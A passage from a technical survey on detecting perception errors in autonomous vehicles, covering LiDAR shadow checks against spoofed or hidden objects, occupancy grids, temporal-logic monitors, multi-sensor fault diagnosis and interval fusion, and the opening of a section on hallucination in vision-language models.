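A laser pulse that hits a car stops there, so the LiDAR receives no points from the ground directly behind the car. The length of this empty region, the car's shadow, follows from similar triangles. Let *H* be the height of the sensor, *h* the height of the object and *d* the distance from the sensor to the object's far edge. The lowest beam that clears the object drops by H − h over the distance *d*. It must drop by another *h*, at the same slope, to reach the ground at the end of the shadow, *l* metres further on:

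l / h = d / (H − h), so l = d × h / (H − h).

With the sensor at 1.8 m and an object 1.5 m tall at 10 m, the beam that just clears the object drops 0.3 m in the first 10 m. It needs another 50 m to drop the remaining 1.5 m to the ground, so the shadow reaches 60 m from the sensor.

| Height of an object at 10 m | Length of shadow | Shadow ends at |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 m | 1.25 m | 11.25 m |
| 1.0 m | 12.5 m | 22.5 m |
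| 1.5 m | 50 m | 60 m |
| 1.8 m or more | no end | sensor's maximum range |

The formula assumes flat ground. If the road behind the 1.5 m object climbs by 2%, the shadow shrinks from 50 m to 30 m. If the road falls by 3% or more, the shadow never ends, because the beam falls by only 3%.

A reported object is suspect if it casts no shadow, since laser pulses seem to have passed through it. A shadow that no reported object could have cast suggests that the detector missed something.

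### Shadow-Catcher

In *Shadow-Catcher*, Hau, Demetriou and colleagues (2020) built an automatic test that uses missing shadows to detect false detections. They first checked by hand that real objects have shadows, and could identify one for 597 of 607 objects in 120 KITTI scenes. The exceptions included people standing in front of a vehicle, whose shadows could not be separated from the vehicle.

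For each reported object, the software takes these steps:

1. It draws lines from the LiDAR through the corners of the object's box. The two outermost lines bound the shadow, and the formula above gives its length.
2. It examines only the lowest 20 cm above the ground, to avoid points from branches and signs that overhang the shadow.
3. It gives each point in this space a weight. Points near the centre line or just behind the object count most, because stray points tend to lie near the edges.
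4. It combines the weights into a score and flags the object if the score exceeds 0.2.

Shadow-Catcher was tested on 600 KITTI scenes with fake cars, pedestrians and cyclists inserted 5 to 8 m ahead of the vehicle. Each fake had at most 200 LiDAR points, the most that attackers had managed to inject at the time. A 2 m by 2 m patch of open ground 5 to 10 m away normally returns about 860 points, so many pulses pass between the fake points and hit the ground behind them. Shadow-Catcher flagged 94% of the fakes and 6.9% of the real objects, taking 3 to 21 milliseconds per object. It missed fakes where the LiDAR already had no ground points. Most false alarms occurred when a larger object behind the real one added points to its shadow.

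These rates may be optimistic because the team chose the 20 cm layer and the cut-off using the same scenes, and took the real objects' boxes from human labels. A detector's box that is half a metre off would put the expected shadow in the wrong place.

Even at these rates, a vehicle should not delete every flagged object. If 10 of 1,000 reported objects are fake, Shadow-Catcher flags about 9 of them and about 68 real objects.

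Hau and colleagues limit the shadow check to 10 m. Farther away, the ground returns so few points that an attacker with 200 points could imitate a real shadow. The limit may be less strict for accidental hallucinations, which don't imitate anything, but sparse ground points also make a missing shadow harder to notice. A car at 48 km/h needs 25.8 m to stop on dry asphalt, so it would be braking for a phantom before the shadow check applied.

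The test also catches only one kind of hallucination, a detection where there is no solid object. In the street scene with thirteen candidates, the detector mistook a pole, a bush and a street sign for people. All three would pass the test because they are solid and cast shadows. Only the reflection reported as a car might fail.

A mirror reflection would probably pass this test too, because laser pulses that bounce off a mirror travel on to a real car and stop there, leaving an empty region behind the car's mirror image. *MirrorGuard* (Bouferroum, Alla and colleagues, 2026) looks for the mirror instead. The software searches each scan for large flat surfaces and flags any points beyond them, because a pulse can't pass through an opaque surface. It also checks that these points are darker than their surroundings, since each pulse loses light at the mirror twice, and requires consistent results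 from several scans. On nine recordings of a real mirror, it removed 96.3% of the reflection's points and kept 99.99% of all others. Glass is harder because it isn't opaque, so points behind a shop window may belong to a reflection or to real people inside.

### Shadows that no reported object explains

Hau, Demetriou and Lupu (2022), in *Using 3D Shadows to Detect Object Hiding Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, reversed the test to find missed objects. Their software divides a strip 10 m wide and 30 m long in front of the car into 30 cm cells and groups the cells near the ground that contain no LiDAR points. It then traces lines from these cells back to the sensor and collects the points along them. Any collected points outside all of the detector's boxes probably belong to an object it missed.

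In 7,480 KITTI scenes, this method matched shadows to 98.4% of the 10,426 labelled objects in the strip. The rest stood near the strip's edge, so their shadows fell outside it. The reported false-positive rate was 11.9%, from unlabelled obstacles such as road dividers and traffic lights. A car should avoid these too, but flagging every traffic light would not help find missed pedestrians. The program took 36.5 seconds per scene, which is far too slow for driving.

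The team simulated each miss by deleting an object from the list of labels. The 98.4% is therefore evidence that most nearby objects cast a usable shadow, but it doesn't measure how many of a real detector's misses the method would find. Objects that real detectors miss are more often small, distant or half hidden.

Low and distant objects are hard cases for this method. A plank 20 cm high at 10 m has a shadow only about four cells long. At 25 to 30 m, the ground returns about 73 points per 2 m by 2 m patch, or 1.6 per cell, which leaves many cells empty by chance. The method also needs points from an obstacle to locate it, so it cannot locate an object that absorbs the laser light, even though the object leaves a shadow.

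It also cannot find the child behind the van. The van is taller than the sensor, so its shadow extends indefinitely, and the child stands inside it. Because the detector has reported the van, the software attributes the whole empty region to the van.

### Maps of unobserved space

A planner can still account for the hidden child if it has a record of which places the sensor has not observed. An object list doesn't provide this record, because it shows no objects for either an empty road or a hidden pavement. An occupancy grid provides it by dividing the ground into cells and storing the probability *p* that each cell is occupied.

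A new cell starts at 0.5. A laser pulse that passes through lowers the value, and a pulse that ends there raises it. Cells behind an obstacle stay at 0.5 because no pulse reaches them. Software usually stores the value as

L = ln(p / (1 − p)),

so that it can simply add each new piece of evidence. Suppose a passing pulse adds −0.4 and a hit adds 0.85. After five passes, L is −2.0 and the cell's probability is 0.12. After three hits, L is 2.55 and the probability is 0.93.

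The planner can then treat a cell near 0.5 as possibly occupied and choose a speed at which it could still stop. Suppose a parked van hides the pavement 15 m ahead. With a reaction time of one second on dry asphalt, the stopping formula used earlier allows about 33 km/h. At 5 m from the hidden area it allows only 14 km/h, so a planner that assumed a child could appear instantly from any hidden cell would drive very slowly past every parked car. Planners can drive faster if they assume a limit on how quickly a hidden person moves. A child who runs at 3 m/s and must cover 1.5 m to reach the car's path needs half a second, in which a car at 30 km/h travels about 4 m. Choosing the child's assumed speed is a judgement about acceptable risk that can't be derived from the map.

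The grid also helps with objects that the detector fails to recognise. A missed pedestrian who returns enough laser points still fills a few cells, and the planner can avoid those cells without knowing what they contain. But false points fill cells too, so a mirror phantom can stop a car through the grid even if the detector labels it only as unknown, as Bouferroum and colleagues explain. In their simulation, the undefended car stopped for the phantom in every attack run, and a car following it hit it from behind.

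Glass causes the opposite error. When a pulse passes through a glass wall, the map marks the space behind the wall as free, along with the cell that contains the wall. The map then lists a solid obstacle as observed and empty, which is worse than listing it as unknown.

### Rules about time

Many detectors process each frame separately, so their errors can produce sequences that make no physical sense. In *Model Assertions for Monitoring and Improving ML Models*, Kang, Raghavan and colleagues (2020) wrote short programs, called model assertions, that look for such sequences and other implausible output. They tested three assertions on night-time street video, using a detector trained on still photos, and examined 50 flagged cases for each assertion by hand.

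| Rule | What it flags | Detector wrong in |
|---|---|---|
| Flicker | an object that vanishes and soon returns | 48 of 50 cases |
| Appear | an object that is present only briefly | 44 of 50 cases |
| Multibox | three vehicle boxes that overlap heavily | 50 of 50 cases |

Some of the errors had confidence scores around the 94th percentile of all boxes, so an alarm for low scores would have missed them. The team measured precision but not recall, so the number of errors that passed all three rules is unknown.

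Such rules can also improve the detector. When a car vanishes for one frame, software can fill in its box from the neighbouring frames and use the result as a training label. Further training on 1,000 frames, 750 of them flagged for flicker, raised the detector's mAP on this video from 34.4% to 49.9% without new human labels. Limits can also be learned instead of written by hand. *Finding Label and Model Errors in Perception Data With Learned Observation Assertions* (Kang, Arechiga and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that uses existing labels and models to learn what normal output looks like. Its ranking of suspected errors was up to twice as precise as those of earlier methods, including model assertions.

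Rules that check detections over time need frequent frames. Kang and colleagues could not use the flicker rule on nuScenes because its annotated frames, at two per second, were too far apart. A car at 50 km/h moves about 7 m between frames.

### A rule in temporal logic

Temporal logic is a formal language for statements about sequences. An engineer writes a rule in it, and a general program checks the rule, so each new rule doesn't need its own monitor. Balakrishnan, Deshmukh and colleagues (2021), in *PerceMon*, built such a program for perception. One of their rules, in plain words, is that if the detector reports an object with a score above 0.8, well inside the image, it must also have reported that object in the previous frame with a score above 0.7. In slightly simplified notation:

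□ ∀a ((score(a) > 0.8 ∧ inside(a)) → ● (present(a) ∧ score(a) > 0.7)).

Here □ means "in every frame", ∀a "for every object *a*", ∧ "and", → "implies" and ● "in the previous frame". The condition *inside* prevents alarms for objects that have just entered at the edge of the image. The hypothetical scores below show what the rule can and can't detect.

| Object | Frame 1 | Frame 2 | Frame 3 | Frame 4 | Alarm |
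|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyclist, missed once | 0.91 | 0.88 | none | 0.90 | frame 4 |
| Reflection reported as a car | none | none | 0.84 | none | frame 3 |
| Child who steps out from behind a van | none | none | 0.86 | 0.92 | frame 3 |
| Pedestrian whom the detector never finds | none | none | none | none | never |

The alarm for the cyclist comes when the detector has found the cyclist again. A rule that instead requires every confidently detected object to be detected again in the next frame would raise the alarm in frame 3. It would also raise a false alarm whenever a cyclist rides behind a bus.

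Balakrishnan's team ran the monitor in the CARLA simulator, in scenes such as a cyclist crossing a dark road, but measured only its computing time, not how many errors it found. The rule above took 14 microseconds per frame with five objects and 540 with ten. Both times are short, but the steep rise could matter on a crowded street.

Hekmatnejad, Hoxha and colleagues (2022), in *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles*, extended this type of logic to relations in space, so that a rule can forbid objects from "teleporting" between frames. Another rule requires each new object to receive a class within one second and then keep it. In a KITTI recording, a detected cyclist was relabeled as a pedestrian two frames later, which broke the rule. They suggest a looser version that requires the right class in four of five frames. Their tool works on recordings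 after the drive.

The changing labels that Uber's software gave Elaine Herzberg in Tempe are the kind of error this rule is meant to catch. But the rule only works if a tracker correctly links detections of the same object. If the tracker starts a new object with every new label, no object ever changes class and the monitor raises no alert. This weakness is realistic, because Uber's software stopped using Herzberg's earlier positions each time her label changed. The rule could also flag real changes, such as when a cyclist gets off and walks.

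### Learned rules and learned tracks

Rules about the object list can't refer to an object that is missing from it. *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) uses rules about the whole image instead. A pretrained network converts each image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and similar scenes get similar embeddings. An engineer supplies reference images of a situation, such as a robot's gripper holding nothing. The monitor treats the situation as present while the distance between the current image's embedding and the nearest reference embedding stays below a threshold. In one example, the rule required the gripper to stay empty, with a threshold of 0.409. The distances in four successive frames were 0.327, 0.374, 0.403 and 0.427, so the last frame broke the rule.

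The team scored the monitor by F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. It reached 0.80 to 0.85 on simple rules for a simulated vehicle, and an average of 0.82 on simulated robot arms, where the best competing monitor had 0.79. On recordings of real arms it reached 0.81. The tests checked what a robot was doing, such as whether it had reached a goal or grasped a block, not whether a detector had missed an object. The method is therefore unproven for finding missed objects, and a distant pedestrian may hardly change the embedding of a whole street.

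A network can also learn how objects normally move. *Online Monitoring Framework for Automotive Time Series Data using JEPA Embeddings* (Fertig, Chandra Sekaran and colleagues, 2026) describes a network trained on 18,253 object tracks from nuScenes, each with positions, speeds and orientations over time. During training, the software hid four time steps of a track, and the network learned to predict its internal description of the hidden steps from the rest of the track. A standard outlier test then compared the descriptions of new tracks with those of the training tracks.

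The team created anomalies by adding about 5 m/s to an object's speed at one time step. The monitor's AUROC was 0.877, compared with 0.698 for the best outlier test on the raw tracks. The monitor caught 23.4% of the altered tracks at a false-alarm rate of 1%, and 52.9% at 5%. At the threshold where it caught 95% of them, it also flagged 52.8% of the normal tracks.

A simple limit on acceleration might catch many of these anomalies. A jump of 5 m/s in half a second, for example, is an acceleration of 10 m/s², more than the roughly 7 m/s² used for a braking car in the dry-road stopping formula. The team did not include such a limit for comparison, so it is hard to say how much of this requires a neural network. The training tracks also came from an automatic tracker, so the network may have learned the tracker's habitual errors as normal. Each track had to contain at least eight time steps,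 or 3.5 seconds from first to last, which excludes brief hallucinations and pedestrians who have just appeared. The wait for eight steps matters less for the monitor's main intended use, which Fertig and colleagues describe as collecting unusual cases for later analysis.

### Sudden arrivals and lasting misses

The child who steps out from behind the van breaks the same rule as a reflection that appears for one frame. If the software deleted or held back every object that broke it, it would ignore the child just when the car needed to react. A map of the space the sensors can't see can help tell the two apart. A child can plausibly appear at the edge of a hidden region, but an object is much less plausible in the middle of a road that the LiDAR found empty a tenth of a second earlier, because even a person running at 3 m/s covers only 30 cm in that time. This check fails if the earlier map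 was wrong, for instance because the object is behind glass or too low for the laser to hit.

A frozen camera image passes every continuity rule, since nothing in it vanishes, jumps or changes class. In the General Motors study *Fault Diagnosis for the Perception Software in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Hu checks for this separately by computing the mean squared difference between successive frames. A live camera produces some noise even when the car is parked, so a difference of zero points to a fault.

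Lasting misses have no such remedy. A detector that misses a pedestrian in one frame is more likely to miss them in the next, because the pedestrian's clothes, the light and the detector's weaknesses stay the same. If misses were random, a detector that missed a pedestrian in 10% of frames would miss ten in a row only once in ten billion cases. The flicker rule is best at finding brief misses, which do the least harm because trackers can often bridge a single missed frame. Hu notes that an earlier run-time check may also fail to cover objects missing from consecutive frames. A pedestrian missed from the first frame onwards never vanishes, jumps or changes class in the detector's output. Unless that pedestrian leaves a trace in the shadows or the occupancy grid, only information from outside this sensor can reveal the error.

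## What can several sensors reveal that one cannot?

When a camera detector misses a pedestrian, a LiDAR or radar on the same car may still detect someone there. The software then has two different object lists and needs a rule for deciding what to do.

### Choosing a rule for disagreement

Suppose that each sensor, together with its detector, misses 2% of real objects and reports an object in 2% of empty places, and that these errors are independent. If the car accepts any object that either of two sensors reports, it misses only the objects that both miss, 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.04%. But it also accepts every false detection from either sensor, so these rise to 1 − 0.98² = 3.96%. Requiring both sensors to report an object reverses the two figures. With three sensors, the car can accept an object that at least two of them report. Its rate of misses, and also of false detections, is then

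3 × 0.02² × 0.98 + 0.02³ ≈ 0.12%.

| Rule | Missed objects | False detections in empty places |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 2% | 2% |
| Either of two | 0.04% | 3.96% |
| Both of two | 3.96% | 0.04% |
| Two of three | 0.12% | 0.12% |

Engineers call a single cause that disables several sensors at once a common-cause failure. If such a failure blinds all three sensors to 0.5% of objects, the miss rate under the two-of-three rule becomes 0.005 + 0.995 × 0.0012, or about 0.62%, five times as high as before. Halving each sensor's own miss rate from 2% to 1% lowers the total only to 0.53%. The sensors also agree with each other during such a failure, so a monitor that compares them raises no alarm.

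Comparing sensors can fail to reveal an error when the same cause affects all of them. A van can hide a child from every sensor on the car, fog affects both cameras and LiDAR, and several sensors may share a faulty power supply. Detectors can also make the same error for a shared reason. *Monitoring of Perception Systems* (Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone, 2022) gives the example of two classifiers trained on similar data. If both give an object the same wrong label, comparing them does not reveal the error.

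The shared failure rate is hard to measure because annotators often work from the same sensors' data and, as in nuScenes, may leave out objects that those sensors missed.

### Noticing a fault and finding its source

Fault detection means noticing that something is wrong, and fault identification means finding which part. If the camera's list shows a clear road and the LiDAR's list has a pedestrian, at least one of them is wrong, unless the error is in the comparison. Detection is enough for the car to brake, but continuing to drive on the remaining sensors requires identifying which one to ignore.

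When a camera and a LiDAR disagree, their past error rates help a little in judging which is wrong. If the camera is wrong 5% of the time in similar conditions and the LiDAR 1%, the camera is about five times as likely to be at fault. A car that always trusted the LiDAR would still choose wrongly in about one disagreement in six.

*Monitoring and Diagnosability of Perception Systems* (Antonante, Spivak and Carlone, 2021) adapts a method from the 1960s for finding faulty processors in a computer. In its diagnostic graph, each point is a module, such as a camera detector or the fusion stage, and each line is a test of one module against another. The full set of test results is called the syndrome. A system is κ-diagnosable if the syndrome always identifies every faulty module when no more than κ modules are faulty.

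A system with three modules, camera, LiDAR and radar, can compare the outputs of each pair. The outputs match if both modules are correct and differ if only one is faulty. If both are faulty, their outputs may still match if they make the same error.

| Faulty modules | Camera–LiDAR | Camera–radar | LiDAR–radar |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | pass | pass | pass |
| Camera | fail | fail | pass |
| LiDAR | fail | pass | fail |
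| Radar | pass | fail | fail |
| Camera and LiDAR, same error | pass | fail | fail |
| Camera and LiDAR, different errors | fail | fail | fail |
| All three, same error | pass | pass | pass |

If there is at most one fault, each syndrome has only one explanation. But a faulty radar produces the same syndrome as a camera and a LiDAR that both miss a pedestrian in fog. In the fog case, software that assumed a single fault would discard the radar's report, the only correct one.

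For a system of *N* modules, the paper gives three conditions that must all hold for κ faults to be identifiable:

1. κ ≤ (N − 1) / 2, so the faulty modules are a minority.
2. At least κ other modules test each module.
3. For every whole number *p* from 0 to κ − 1, any group of N − 2κ + p modules tests more than *p* modules outside the group.

Three modules can meet these conditions for one fault. For example, the camera could test the LiDAR, the LiDAR the radar, and the radar the camera, so that each module has one tester and tests one other. Identifying two faults takes at least five modules. Each module needs two testers, and any two modules must together test at least two of the other three.

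The theorem assumes that a correct module always gives a correct test result. Real comparisons also fail for harmless reasons, for example when two sensors measure slightly different positions for the same car.

### An overturned truck in simulation

The 2021 team built a monitor called PerSyS and tested it in a simulator on Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software. The graph included the camera, LiDAR and radar detectors and the fusion stage. A test comparing two modules failed if one reported an object in the other's field of view and the other reported no matching object. With these four modules, the monitor could identify one fault. When it also compared successive outputs, it could identify two.

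The test scene copied a 2020 crash in Taiwan, in which a Tesla on Autopilot hit an overturned truck. The team ran 40 drives, ten in each of four conditions, and a truck blocked the lane in 20 of them. Apollo failed to detect the truck in 14 of those 20 drives and crashed each time. PerSyS raised a critical alarm when modules gave conflicting results about an object in the car's own lane.

| Conditions | Correct critical alarms | False critical alarms | Average time from failure to impact |
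|---|---|---|---|
| Clear, noon | 100% | 0% | 4.17 s |
| Night | 99.42% | 0.58% | 3.65 s |
| Rain | 91.53% | 8.47% | 4.04 s |
| Traffic | 94.96% | 5.04% | 4.11 s |

At Apollo's default speed of 25 mph (40 km/h), a car travels about 45 m in four seconds and needs about 20 m to stop on a dry road. An alarm at the start of the failure would therefore leave enough room to stop.

Antonante and colleagues conclude that PerSyS would have prevented nearly all the accidents. The percentages are weaker evidence for this than they look. The correct and false alarms add up to 100% in every row, so they appear to be shares of the alarms raised, in which case a crash without any alarm would not lower them. To get 99.42% from ten drives, each drive must also have contributed many alarms, and alarms from the same drive are not independent.

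In rain, the camera detector reported patches of wet road as obstacles, and PerSyS would have stopped the car for some of them. Disagreements about other lanes and pavements were far more common. They produced low-severity alarms without a collision in 4% of cases at night and 68% in traffic. Many of these alarms pointed to real camera errors that happened not to matter.

In a separate test of the car's position, identifying the faulty modules was harder than detecting a fault. The team fed false GPS data to Apollo for 0.1 to 0.4 seconds at a time. PerSyS detected the fault in every test, but it never identified the faulty modules from a single set of outputs. With two successive sets, it identified them in 46% of cases. The false GPS data had also corrupted the fused position estimate, so two modules were faulty in a system that could identify only one. When modules use each other's outputs,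 one cause can produce several faults, even if the sensors are independent.

The 2022 follow-up drops the assumption that tests are reliable and gives each test a probability of catching a given fault and a probability of a false alarm. The software then looks for the most likely set of faults. For Apollo, Antonante and colleagues used 18 tests, three for each of six pairs of modules. The tests check for different numbers of objects, positions more than 2.5 m apart, and different classes.

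Comparing the number of objects each sensor finds is a crude test. If the camera finds only a car and the LiDAR finds only a pedestrian, both lists contain one object and the count test passes. The position or class test may fail, but the software could record two missed objects as one object in the wrong place.

The follow-up also limits how many mistakes such a monitor should make on average. With probability 1 − δ,

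expected mistakes ≤ measured mistakes + N × √(ln(2/δ) / (2W)),

where *N* is now the number of possible faults, *W* the number of independent labelled situations, and a mistake is a fault that the monitor wrongly reports or overlooks. The Apollo graph has 16 possible faults. With 1,000 situations and δ = 0.05, the last term is 0.69, so even a monitor that made no mistakes in testing could average up to 0.69 per situation in operation. Lowering that to 0.07 would take about 100,000 independent situations.

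### Combining distances

Working sensors rarely report exactly the same distance, so a comparison needs some tolerance. *Tolerating Failures of Continuous-Valued Sensors* (Marzullo, 1990) represents each reading as an interval that contains the true value if the sensor is working. If at most *f* of *n* sensors are faulty, the true value must lie in at least *n* − *f* intervals. The procedure finds the smallest and largest values that meet this condition and returns the interval between them.

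Suppose the camera places an object at 38–46 m, the radar at 40–42 m and the LiDAR at 20–21 m, and at most one of them is wrong. The true distance must then lie in at least two of these intervals. Only distances of 40–42 m do, so the object must be in that range. The LiDAR's interval lies outside it, so the LiDAR is the faulty sensor.

This works only if all three readings refer to the same object. If the LiDAR measured a pedestrian at 20 m while the camera and radar measured a car behind the pedestrian, all three readings would be correct, but the procedure would discard the LiDAR's. The software has to match readings to objects before combining them, and a matching error can make a correct reading look like a sensor fault.

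The fused interval can also contain impossible values. If the camera reports 38–46 m, the radar 38–40 m and the LiDAR 44–46 m, the true distance is near one end or the other. Marzullo's procedure always returns a single interval, so it gives the whole range from 38 to 46 m. A cautious planner would use 38 m.

*Formal Verification of Marzullo's Sensor Fusion Interval* (Rushby, 2002) gives a computer-checked proof that Marzullo's interval always contains the true value under the method's assumptions. Rushby generally prefers a later method by Schmid and Schossmaier, because a small change in the readings causes only a small change in its result, while Marzullo's result can jump. For example, if the camera places an object at 38–46 m, the radar at 40–42 m and the LiDAR at 46–47 m, Marzullo's fused interval is 40–46 m. If the LiDAR reading moves 1 cm further away, it no longer touches the camera's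 interval, and the result shrinks to 40–42 m.

### What a majority vote assumes

Both the diagnostic graph and Marzullo's intervals lead to the general rule that a system needs at least 2*f* + 1 sensors to tolerate *f* arbitrary faults. With that many, the correct sensors form a majority, which computer scientists call an honest majority.

*A Secure Sensor Fusion Framework for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2021) reaches the same limit by averaging. If up to *q* of *N* sensors may be under attack, the software measures how far the readings in each group of *N* − *q* sensors lie from that group's average. With readings of 42, 41 and 20.5 m and one possible attack, the pair 42 and 41 lies closest to its average. If *N* is greater than 2*q*, every group contains at least one correct sensor. A false reading in a closely matching group must therefore lie near a correct one, which limits the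 damage it can do.

A majority of correct sensors is not enough if a faulty sensor can also report an interval that is far too wide. Suppose the radar correctly reports 40–42 m, the camera correctly reports 41–49 m, and a faulty LiDAR reports 30–60 m. Every distance from 40 to 49 m lies in at least two intervals, so the fused interval is wider than either correct one. Marzullo shows that ruling this out requires more than 3f sensors when f are faulty, which means at least four for one fault. In simulations with ten sensors, *Optimal Fault-Tolerant Data Fusion in Sensor Networks* (2022) found that his method performed well as long as no more than a third were faulty.

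These counts include only sensors that observe the same object. The racing car in Abu Dhabi, for example, has only one camera and one radar that can detect a car behind it. Comparing the two can reveal a disagreement, but there is no majority to settle it. A second detector using the same camera's images would add a third report, but dirt on the lens could make both camera-based reports wrong.

Marzullo also requires the sensors to fail independently. Fog can break this assumption, and so can an attacker who deceives several sensors at once. If the majority is wrong as a result, the vote removes the correct report.

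### Dependability cages

Researchers at Clausthal University of Technology in Germany have built monitors that compare camera and LiDAR detections on real vehicles. The monitors are part of a larger safety system that the researchers call a dependability cage.

Comparing every object would cause too many alarms. If a camera and a LiDAR each miss 2% of objects independently, they disagree about 3.9% of them. In a scene with ten objects, they would disagree about at least one in about a third of frames. The team therefore checks only a safe zone around the car, which the software calculates from speed, steering angle, braking distance and the car's dimensions.

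*A Method for the Runtime Validation of AI-based Environment Perception* (Aslam, Buragohain and colleagues, 2024) describes a monitor based on the requirement that at least two sensor sources consistently detect every object in the zone. The monitor removes objects outside the zone and detections that are too old, then compares the class, distance, width and height of the objects left in each detector's list. If both lists are empty, it reports agreement, so it raises no alarm when both detectors miss a pedestrian.

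The team tested this on a stationary one-eighth-scale model car. The monitor raised an alarm when only the LiDAR camera detected a wooden dummy inside the zone. It raised none when the dummy stood outside the zone, or when both sensors detected a traffic light. These three cases show that the program follows its rule, but they don't measure its error rates. The two lists were also not fully independent. Both came from the same type of detector, and the software apparently took the distances in both from the LiDAR camera. An error in that camera's depth data could therefore shift both distances equally, and the comparison would miss it.

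In *Connected Dependability Cage*, Aslam, Habib and colleagues (2026) moved the monitor to a Volkswagen ID.3 in a car park. They placed a box with a picture of a car on it in the vehicle's path. The camera detector reported a truck, while the LiDAR detector registered some points but assigned no class. When the box entered the safe zone, the monitor triggered an emergency stop.

Stopping was reasonable because the box was a real obstacle, even though the truck was not. The monitor did not need to determine which detector was right. The full design uses a majority vote among several different detectors to remove inconsistent outputs before fusion. A test with two detectors can't show whether that vote would remove the faulty output.

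In a second test, a person lay on the ground in front of the car. A separate monitor classified the camera image as unlike its training data and triggered a stop. After the team retrained the detector on the recording, it recognised the person, and the monitor no longer raised an alarm or stopped the car. This is an improvement only if the planner now brakes for the person, which the test did not examine. Recognising the person again in much the same scene is also weak evidence that the detector would recognise someone lying in a different position on another road.

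In unfamiliar scenes, the design falls back on a program without a neural network, which groups LiDAR points and fits simple shapes to them, such as rectangles for vehicles and cylinders for pedestrians. This program avoids the blind spots of a trained detector, but it still depends on the LiDAR, and a person lying down doesn't fit an upright cylinder. Aslam and colleagues have not yet tested the switch to this fallback.

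### Checks with data from other vehicles

Adding sensors to the car does not help it detect the child behind the van if the van blocks all of them, but a car across the street may have a clear view. In *Connected Vehicle Perception Monitoring*, Castelino, Rothemann and colleagues propose combining the object lists of nearby cars and roadside sensors into a shared model of the scene. Pedestrians and cyclists could add their positions through their phones. If two other cars and a roadside camera report the child, and the car approaching the van does not, the monitor can flag a miss.

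A European standard for these messages already includes confidence values for an object's existence, class and measurements. But the monitor is limited by the quality of the data it receives, and a detector in another car can be just as overconfident. Cars from the same manufacturer may also use the same detector and share its blind spots, even when they view the scene from different angles.

Delay is another problem. A car at 50 km/h moves about 4 m in 0.3 seconds. If the software compares a delayed report of the car's position with a current one, it may count the same car as both a miss and a false detection. The software can compensate by predicting the car's movement, but the prediction may be wrong. Ignoring late messages would reduce these errors, but a late message might contain the only report of the child.

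A monitor on a roadside computer would be independent of the car's hardware, but it would add delay and have access only to the data in the messages. An onboard monitor could use more of the car's internal data, but it would need computing power and protection from faults in the system it checks. Castelino and colleagues suggest combining the two. Their paper describes a concept and a planned simulation, with no test results, and the idea works only if other equipped vehicles or sensors are nearby.

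### The dispute over cameras alone

Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, argues that extra sensors make a car less safe because, if radar or LiDAR contradicts the cameras, it is unclear which to trust. He also argues that people drive with their eyes, so cameras and a good enough neural network should suffice. Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's AI work until 2022, adds that besides paying for each sensor, a company must calibrate it, maintain its software and secure a supply of parts.

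Developers of multi-sensor cars, such as Waymo, reply that different sensors fail under different conditions. LiDAR measures distance in the dark, and radar works in fog that obscures a camera's view. Aslam and colleagues call their version of this principle "safety in numbers", meaning that no single failure should disable perception. They also accept part of Musk's premise, writing that a system cannot determine from redundancy alone which perception path is correct.

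Musk is right that two sensors can't settle a disagreement by voting, but a car can slow down when they disagree without deciding which one is right. Removing one sensor doesn't fix the other's errors, and it removes the disagreements that could reveal them. In the earlier example, a camera alone still misses 2% of objects, and the car has no other sensor that could detect them.

A poor second sensor can still make driving worse. If a radar reports objects in 10% of empty places, a car that brakes for anything the camera or radar reports will brake unnecessarily in 11.8% of them. That is a good reason to remove or replace that radar, but not every radar or LiDAR. Comparing crash statistics for Tesla and Waymo doesn't show whether a second sensor makes driving safer, because the cars also differ in their software, their routes and whether a human supervises.

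The comparison with human eyes leaves out that drivers slow down or stop when they can't see. To do the same, a camera-only car has to detect when its view has become too poor, without another kind of sensor to reveal what it is missing. NHTSA is examining whether Tesla's cars do this reliably in its visibility investigation.

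## Do vision-language models make the same errors?

A vision-language model takes an image with a question or instruction and responds in words. Like a detector, it can miss or hallucinate objects, but it has a further source of error because its answers depend partly on patterns learned from text.

Most vision-language models have three parts, according to *HALP* (Kogilathota, E G and colleagues, 2026). A vision encoder converts patches of the image into lists of numbers. A projection layer converts those lists into the format the language model uses for words. The language model then processes the image and the question together and produces the answer one word, or part of a word, at a time. None of these steps has to draw a box, so a monitor may have no scored candidate boxes to examine.

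Researchers are trying vision-language models on vehicles and drones because they may better handle situations that are rare in driving data. Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) describe several examples in *CHAI*. DriveLM answers a series of questions about the road, such as whether there is a pedestrian, before choosing an action. On drones, CloudTrack uses an ordinary detector to find cars and a vision-language model to decide which one fits a description. Another drone system chooses a roof for an emergency landing.

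### Context that outweighs the image

The language model gives each possible next word a probability that depends on the image and on the words so far. If a caption begins "people at the crossing are waiting for the", "traffic light" is a likely continuation even if the photo doesn't show one. *Hallucinations Leave a Grounding Signature* (2026) therefore treats the model's confidence as a measure of how plausible the next word is, and a word can be highly plausible without support from the image.

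Suppose that 90% of the crossings in the training data have a traffic light, which is odds of 9 to 1. In a blurred photo of a crossing without a light, the pixels favour "no light" by 3 to 1. Together, these give odds of 3 to 1 that there is a light. A model that answered "yes" would be right about most photos with the same evidence but wrong about this one. Real models don't explicitly do this calculation, but training rewards them for behaving roughly as if they did. The same effect works against anything unusual, so a model may miss a wheelchair user on a motorway because wheelchair users are hardly ever there.

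### CHAIR and POPE

*Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (2018) introduced CHAIR, which compares the objects named in a caption with human annotations of the photo. It has two scores:

CHAIRᵢ = hallucinated objects / all objects mentioned,

CHAIRₛ = captions with a hallucinated object / all captions.

If a caption names a car, a van, a pedestrian, a bench and a traffic light, and only the light is absent from the image, its CHAIRᵢ is 20%. A caption that names only the van scores a perfect 0%, even if the image also shows a child standing beside the van. CHAIRᵢ is one minus precision, so *Exploring Causes and Mitigation of Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models* (2025) also reports recall.

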